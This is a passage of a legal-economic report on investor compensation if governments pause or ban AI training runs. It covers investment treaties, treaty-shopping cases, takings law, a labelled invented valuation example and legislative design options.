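| UAE | United Kingdom (1992), Germany (1997), South Korea (2002), Singapore (2011), Japan (2018) | United States |
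| Saudi Arabia | Germany (1996), South Korea (2002), Japan (2013) | United States, United Kingdom |
| South Korea | United States (KORUS, 2007), Japan (2002), Singapore (2005), United Kingdom (1976) | The EU's trade agreement does not let investors sue, so Europeans need a treaty with their own state |
| Singapore | United States (2003), Japan (2002 and CPTPP), South Korea (2005), United Kingdom (1975 and CPTPP) | A 2018 agreement with the EU needs ratification by every member state |
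| Japan | United Kingdom and Singapore (CPTPP), South Korea (2002), UAE (2018) | United States, EU member states |

The gaps affect American companies abroad too. Quinn Emanuel mentions Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the UAE and a large data centre that xAI has announced in Saudi Arabia. Neither company could sue its host under a treaty with the United States. Each might be protected if it held its investment through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host, such as Japan. But many treaties let a state deny protection to a subsidiary that does no real business in the country where it is registered.

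The bar on treaty claims within the EU may not affect an investor's partners from outside the EU. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* describes a claim against Poland by four EU investors and one from Switzerland. An appeal court had declared the whole award invalid, but the Supreme Court let it stand for the Swiss investor. A claim by the French and Swiss owners of an AI data centre could be split in the same way.

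Investors whose treaty does not let them sue may try to import that right from another treaty through a most-favoured-nation clause, much as Huawei imported a promise of equal treatment. Tribunals disagree about whether this works. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?*, the Swedish Supreme Court held in June 2026 that such clauses can import arbitration provisions. That could help an investor covered by one of the older treaties, though arbitrators sitting outside Sweden do not have to follow the ruling.

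### Restructuring before a dispute

An investor without a suitable treaty can move its shares to a company in a country that has one, if it does so early enough. Philip Morris did this too late in its dispute with Australia.

The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. Philip Morris's Australian business belonged to a Swiss company at the time, and Switzerland had no investment treaty with Australia. Hong Kong did have one, and in February 2011 the group transferred the business to Philip Morris Asia, which was based there. Philip Morris Asia gave notice of its claim four months later.

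In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015), the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights without considering whether Australia's plain packaging law breached the treaty. It held that an investor may not restructure to gain treaty protection once there is a reasonable prospect of the measure it later challenges. Philip Morris argued that the law was still politically uncertain in early 2011, and that it had restructured for other business reasons, including tax. The tribunal thought the government's intention had been clear since it announced the law, and found that the company had not proved that these reasons drove the restructuring.

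An AI investor would face the same question about when a halt became foreseeable. A bill from two members of Congress, such as Sanders and Casar's, gives weaker warning than an announcement by a government that can pass its own laws. An international finding that a class of training runs should stop might be enough warning if the government had promised to follow such findings. Investors who moved their shares to another country after such a finding could lose their claim before any tribunal considered whether the finding was right. Those who moved earlier would be safer, even if they chose the new country partly for its treaties.

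### What lawyers told investors in 2026

Much of the recent writing on this subject comes from law firms that advise investors. Quinn Emanuel's survey is labelled "attorney advertising", and in it the firm urges investors to choose a country with a suitable treaty while planning a data centre. The survey lists many assets that a treaty might protect, including shares, loans, leases, building permits and rights to a grid connection. This list is plausible because many treaties protect every kind of asset. The firm also warns that a lender is not protected just because the borrower is.

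Quinn Emanuel's examples need more caution. The firm presents Vattenfall's nuclear settlement as evidence that the threat of arbitration can produce compensation, but doesn't mention the German Constitutional Court's rulings.

White & Case gives similar advice about AI, and suggests that restrictions imposed without public justification may breach the duty of fair treatment. Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, also expects more claims, and lists limits on AI training and the withdrawal of AI licences among the possible causes. He cites UN figures showing that data centres accounted for more than a fifth of new cross-border investment projects in 2025. These figures are good evidence that investors have more to lose, but little evidence of whether their claims would succeed.

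The most useful case in Quinn Emanuel's survey is *Windstream Energy v. Canada* (2016). An American company had a contract to sell electricity from a planned offshore wind farm in Ontario. The province then imposed a moratorium on offshore wind, saying it needed more scientific research. The tribunal found that the government had done relatively little of that research and had not resolved the position of the company, which could not carry out its contract. It rejected the claim of expropriation but ordered Canada to pay C$25.2 million for unfair treatment.

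A government that paused AI training because the science was uncertain would need to show that someone was working to resolve the uncertainty. It could point to an international body's continuing research, but it would still have to tell the developer what would happen to its permits and contracts during the pause. Ontario's failure to do this was part of the reason Canada lost.

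## How much a halted training run might be worth

The amount a halted AI developer could claim would depend heavily on how the court or tribunal measured its loss. Awards have differed widely for projects that never began production. Canada paid Windstream C$25.2 million over a wind farm, and three years later another tribunal awarded more than $4 billion over a copper mine. An invented example shows how far the methods of measuring loss differ.

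### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer is training a model in a country that recently passed a law permitting such training. On the day the government orders a halt, the project is worth $10 billion, including $2.4 billion of chips that could be used for other work. The developer has spent $3 billion on the project, $1 billion of it after the law passed and before anyone warned of a halt. Its other business in the country, which sells access to existing models, is worth $40 billion.

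The $10 billion is an estimate of what the developer's future income is worth today. Investors pay less for income that arrives later, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because it may never arrive. If a project will earn an amount C in t years and investors want a yearly return of r (the discount rate), then:

present value = C ÷ (1 + r)^t

To value a whole project, an analyst applies this formula to each year's expected income after costs and adds up the results. This is the *discounted cash flow* method, or DCF. A halt pushes all the income back by the same period, so a project worth V loses:

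cost of delay = V × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t)

At a discount rate of 15 percent, a 12-month halt costs the developer about $1.3 billion, or 13 percent of the project's value. A 32-month halt, the length of the building ban at Lake Tahoe, costs about $3.1 billion, or 31 percent.

The formula assumes that the developer can resume training where it stopped, but its chips age during the halt. If they lose $600 million in value a year, replacing the lost capacity adds $600 million to the cost of the shorter halt and $1.6 billion to the cost of the longer one. The chips would have lost this value during training too, but the training would have produced a model.

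The chips can also earn money by running existing models. If they bring in $400 million a year after electricity and staff costs, the developer's loss comes to about $1.5 billion for the 12-month halt and $3.6 billion for the 32-month halt. If demand is strong enough for them to earn $1 billion a year, the losses fall to $0.9 billion and $2.0 billion. The government would therefore ask for the developer's records of unmet demand. The developer might reply that it could not sell so much capacity at once without cutting its prices. The developer may also have borrowed against its chips, as Quinn Emanuel notes companies now do, and a lender could demand repayment if a halt reduced their resale value.

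The two sides would also argue about the discount rate, but it matters far less for a short halt than when the developer claims the value of the whole project. Suppose the $10 billion represents a single payment of $20.1 billion due in five years. Raising the rate from 15 to 30 percent cuts the project's value from $10 billion to $5.4 billion, but a 12-month delay still costs about $1.25 billion, because at the higher rate each year of waiting takes away a larger share of the project's value.

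### The example under four methods

The table applies four methods to the example. The last row assumes that the developer has already proved a breach of an investment treaty.

| Method | 12-month halt | 32-month halt | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| American comparison of value before and after | 15% loss, probably no payment | 36% loss, probably no payment | 76% loss, uncertain |
| German payment for frustrated investments | Probably nothing | Probably little | At most $1 billion |
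| Uruguay test, counting the whole local business | 3% loss, no expropriation | 7% loss, no expropriation | 15% loss, probably no expropriation |
| Full market value under a treaty | $1.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $7.6 billion |

American courts rarely find a taking under *Penn Central* when a property loses less than 50 percent of its value, according to a note on *CCA Associates v. United States* in the legal database Midpage's page for *Colony Cove Properties v. City of Carson* (2018). In *CCA*, a Federal Circuit case, Congress had temporarily stopped an owner of subsidised housing from paying off its mortgage early and charging market rents. The loss looked severe over the restricted years, but the court spread it over the property's whole life, which reduced it to 18 percent. The same approach would make the loss from a temporary halt to training look small.

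Much larger losses have gone without compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles banned brickmaking in a neighbourhood where Hadacheck owned a brickyard. He said the ban cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, or by 92.5 percent. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), an Ohio village's zoning allegedly cut the value of Ambler's industrial land from $10,000 an acre to $2,500. The Supreme Court upheld both measures. However, Hadacheck was challenging his arrest and Ambler wanted the zoning struck down. Neither asked for compensation, which makes the cases weaker precedents for denying it.

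Judges still use the figures as a benchmark. In *Colony Cove Properties v. City of Carson*, the owner of a mobile-home park brought a claim after the city approved a smaller rent increase than the owner wanted. Judge Hurwitz rejected it, citing losses of 75 to 92.5 percent that were not takings. But the Ninth Circuit (2026) wrote in July that neither it nor the Supreme Court has set a minimum loss for a taking. A developer that lost 76 percent of its project's value could therefore bring a claim, but the other *Penn Central* factors would have to favor it. If the court also counted the developer's $40 billion business in existing models, the loss would fall to 15 percent.

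A developer that won its claim might still receive less than $1.5 billion for a 12-month halt. The Supreme Court held in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) that a government must pay for the period in which a regulation amounts to a taking. A court could base that payment on the rent the data centre would have earned during the halt rather than on the developer's lost profits.

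The German method starts with the $1 billion that the developer spent between the vote and the first warning. If the developer spent $800 million of that on chips, it could still use or sell them, which leaves the $200 million spent on electricity, staff and data. Some of that may not count as an investment in property. After a temporary halt, the developer could probably still use most of what it had bought. The developer would have a much larger claim if it held a fixed allowance of training, like the electricity allowances for which Vattenfall received €33.22 per megawatt-hour.

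Under the test that the Philip Morris tribunal applied to Abal, whose profits had recovered, this developer would keep 85 percent of its local value even after a permanent ban. If it sold nothing else there, it would lose 76 percent of its investment. That might still not count as expropriation, because many tribunals expect the loss to be close to total.

A treaty claimant can avoid this problem by proving unfair treatment instead. Tribunals then usually award *full reparation*, which is enough to put the investor where it would have been without the breach. In the example that is the whole loss, so the last row of the table is much higher than the others.

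### The $4 billion award over an unbuilt mine

Tethyan Copper, an Australian company owned by the mining companies Antofagasta of Chile and Barrick of Canada, had explored a large copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. In November 2011 the authorities refused it a mining lease. According to IISD (2019), the tribunal found that officials, including the president and prime minister, had given Tethyan enough assurances to create legitimate expectations. IISD also reports that Pakistan was planning a mine of its own.

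In July 2019 the tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087 billion in damages. Interest and costs brought the total to $5.9 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), the law firm that represented the company. Tethyan had invested just over $240 million, so the damages alone were about 17 times what it had spent.

In ICSID's *Tethyan Copper Company Pty Limited v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2019), the arbitrators asked whether the mine would have opened and made a profit, and whether they could estimate that profit with reasonable confidence. They would have rejected the discounted cash flow method if "fundamental uncertainties" remained. They found none, because Tethyan had completed a detailed feasibility study before the dispute, and its owners had long experience of running copper and gold mines and had been willing to invest much more.

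Pakistan's expert started from the price Antofagasta and Barrick had paid for their shares in 2006 and arrived at a value of no more than $149 million. A conventional DCF calculation, updated from one of the company's planning studies, gave about $3 billion. Tethyan claimed $8.5 billion using what its expert called the "modern" DCF method, which adjusts each source of income for its own risks and then discounts the total at the low rate investors accept on risk-free loans.

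The choice of method mattered because the mine was expected to operate for 56 years. Discounted at a constant 15 percent a year, a dollar earned in year 40 is worth less than half a cent today, so a conventional calculation gives almost no value to the mine's later decades. The tribunal accepted the modern method, which no investment tribunal had used before, but reduced the result because it thought the expert had underestimated some of the risks. Pakistan had already tried to remove one arbitrator, partly because he was acting as a lawyer in another case that involved the same method. *Fear of the unknown*, an article about valuation experts, notes that the challenge failed.

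Pakistan settled in 2022 instead of paying the full award. Barrick returned to develop the mine, and Antofagasta gave up its share for about $900 million.

An AI developer would find it harder to prove its future profits than a mining company would. Copper and gold sell at published prices, while the price of using an AI model can fall sharply within months, and a rival may release a better model before the halted one is finished. A new model may also have only a year or two before it is replaced, so the modern method would add little. In *Rusoro v. Venezuela*, the tribunal refused to use discounted cash flow analysis for a gold miner partly because tightening regulation had made its future income impossible to predict. Governments could make the same objection about AI.

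A developer could point to several models it has already trained and sold. The tribunal in *Vivendi v. Argentina* accepted that an investor without profits from the disputed project might rely on its record with similar ones. Recent offers from investors would also help. In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia*, the tribunal considered discounted cash flow analysis too speculative for an unopened uranium mine and relied on offers that buyers had made for the mine or its owner. But most investors buy shares in an AI company as a whole, so an expert would still have to work out how much of the price reflected the halted model.

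In *Bear Creek v. Peru*, a company claimed about $500 million for a silver mine, but it lacked many permits and faced strong local opposition. The tribunal did not believe that a buyer would have paid for the mine's projected profits, so it awarded $18 million based on what the company had spent. In the invented example, the same approach would subtract the $2.4 billion the developer's chips are still worth from the $3 billion it had spent, so after a permanent ban it would receive $600 million instead of $7.6 billion.

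### Criticism of awards for future profits

In *Compensation Under Investment Treaties*, Bonnitcha and Brewin (2020) object to the gap between what investors such as Tethyan spend and what they receive. They note that the Tethyan award was almost as large as the rescue loan Pakistan had agreed with the International Monetary Fund two months earlier. They also warn that large awards for unbuilt projects encourage corruption, because an investor might bribe officials for a contract it never means to perform and then claim the profits.

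They also complain that compensation under most treaties is all or nothing, which matters more for AI. The strength of the government's reasons may decide whether it breached the treaty, but it does not reduce the payment afterwards. A government that halted a dangerous run but treated the developer unfairly could owe as much as one that had no safety reason. Mehranvar also cites the Tethyan award as payment for speculative profits, and counts 18 known awards above $1 billion by the end of 2025.

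In response to the comparison with spending, the Tethyan tribunal reasoned that exploration costing $240 million can raise a deposit's value by far more, because a buyer then knows how much copper is there and how to extract it. An owner who recovered only its spending would lose that gain. This argument is reasonable for a measured deposit, which stays in the ground whatever happens to the company. It is weaker for a half-trained model, because nobody knows how well the model will perform or sell until the developer finishes it.

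### Why a permanent ban changes the results

A dispute over a temporary halt is mostly about the cost of delay. After a permanent ban, the developer can claim everything except what its chips are worth in other uses, which raises the loss in the example from $3.6 billion to $7.6 billion. A very long halt has nearly the same effect. At a 15 percent discount rate, a five-year delay costs half the project's value and a ten-year delay costs three-quarters, even before counting the chips.

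The line between a pause and a ban may also be unclear. Bernie Sanders has put both into one bill. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the ban on superintelligence also covers a system that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human abilities in many areas. The developer of a powerful model might not know for months whether its run was paused or permanently illegal, and would probably claim the larger loss.

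The government's best response may be that no buyer would have paid $10 billion. If buyers had seen a 40 percent chance of a permanent ban, they would have offered about $7 billion, because a ban would have left them with only the chips. The developer's loss would then be $4.6 billion. Treaties often require arbitrators to ignore any change in price caused by news of the coming expropriation, so the two sides would argue about whether the 40 percent risk was a general risk of regulation or an early sign of the ban.

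### How a legislature could change the bill

Recent proposals give legislators few models for paying developers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt further AI development but keep existing applications, so chips could still generate income and losses would be smaller. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could offer a similar bargain, but the compensation would go to governments rather than developers.

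An expiry date is probably the easiest protection for a government to adopt. It limits the cost of delay and supports the argument that the developer's property will recover its value when the halt ends. The Supreme Court relied on that reasoning in the Lake Tahoe case, but repeated extensions would weaken it. Senator Sanders's March 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has no end date. Data centres could be built or upgraded again only after Congress passed laws on several subjects, including product safety, electricity bills and union jobs, and expressly ended the moratorium. A developer could therefore argue that much of its delay had nothing to do with the danger of AI.

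The bill would also ban exporting chips for AI use to countries without comparable laws. If American owners had to sell their surplus chips at home while construction was frozen, the price would probably fall. In the invented example, the chips might then be worth much less than $2.4 billion, which would increase the developer's claim.

A notice period gives developers time to finish a run or cancel orders. If the developer in the example spent its $1 billion evenly over ten months, a formal warning three months earlier would reduce its maximum claim under the German method by $300 million. But notice may also encourage developers to train as much as possible before the deadline. Legislators could prevent this by banning new runs at once and allowing a notice period only for runs already in progress that the government considers safe enough to finish.

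A compensation clause can set the valuation method before anyone makes a claim. Congress could promise to repay documented spending minus the resale value of the equipment, which would come to $600 million under a permanent ban in the example. A court or tribunal could still award more, although either would normally deduct what the developer had already received. The clause should exclude money spent after the first warning, since a promise to repay all spending would give developers a reason to spend more.

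To limit treaty awards, governments would have to change the treaties. Bonnitcha and Brewin suggest capping compensation at what the investor spent, or at the state's gain from the breach if that is lower. Under this cap, a government that halted a run for safety reasons and gained nothing from it would owe nothing. This would protect governments, but it would also leave a developer uncompensated when the halt was arbitrary.

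A licence that reserves the power to halt training would lower investors' expectations from the start, as the licensing condition did in Allied-General's case. Investors would want a higher return for the risk. If they wanted 20 percent instead of 15, the project in the example would be worth $8.1 billion on the day it got its licence, so the developer would bear part of the cost even if training were never halted.

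The government could also pay for idle chips. In the example, a 12-month halt costs the developer $200 million in ageing chips, after subtracting what the chips earn, or $600 million if the order covers existing models too. Germany did something similar for brown-coal power stations from 2016, agreeing to pay operators about €1.6 billion to keep some of them on standby for four years before closing them. Standby payments for chips would not cover the much larger cost of the delay itself, but they would arrive during the halt, when the developer still had rent and loans to pay.

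Mehranvar recommends political risk insurance in place of treaty claims. The investor pays the premium, and the insurer sets the cover and price when the investment is made, so a later change in the law does not add to the state's debts. The World Bank's insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, had $31.5 billion of guarantees outstanding in 2024. A $10 billion training project would equal almost a third of that. Insurers would also have to decide whether a halt ordered in good faith for safety counted as an expropriation.
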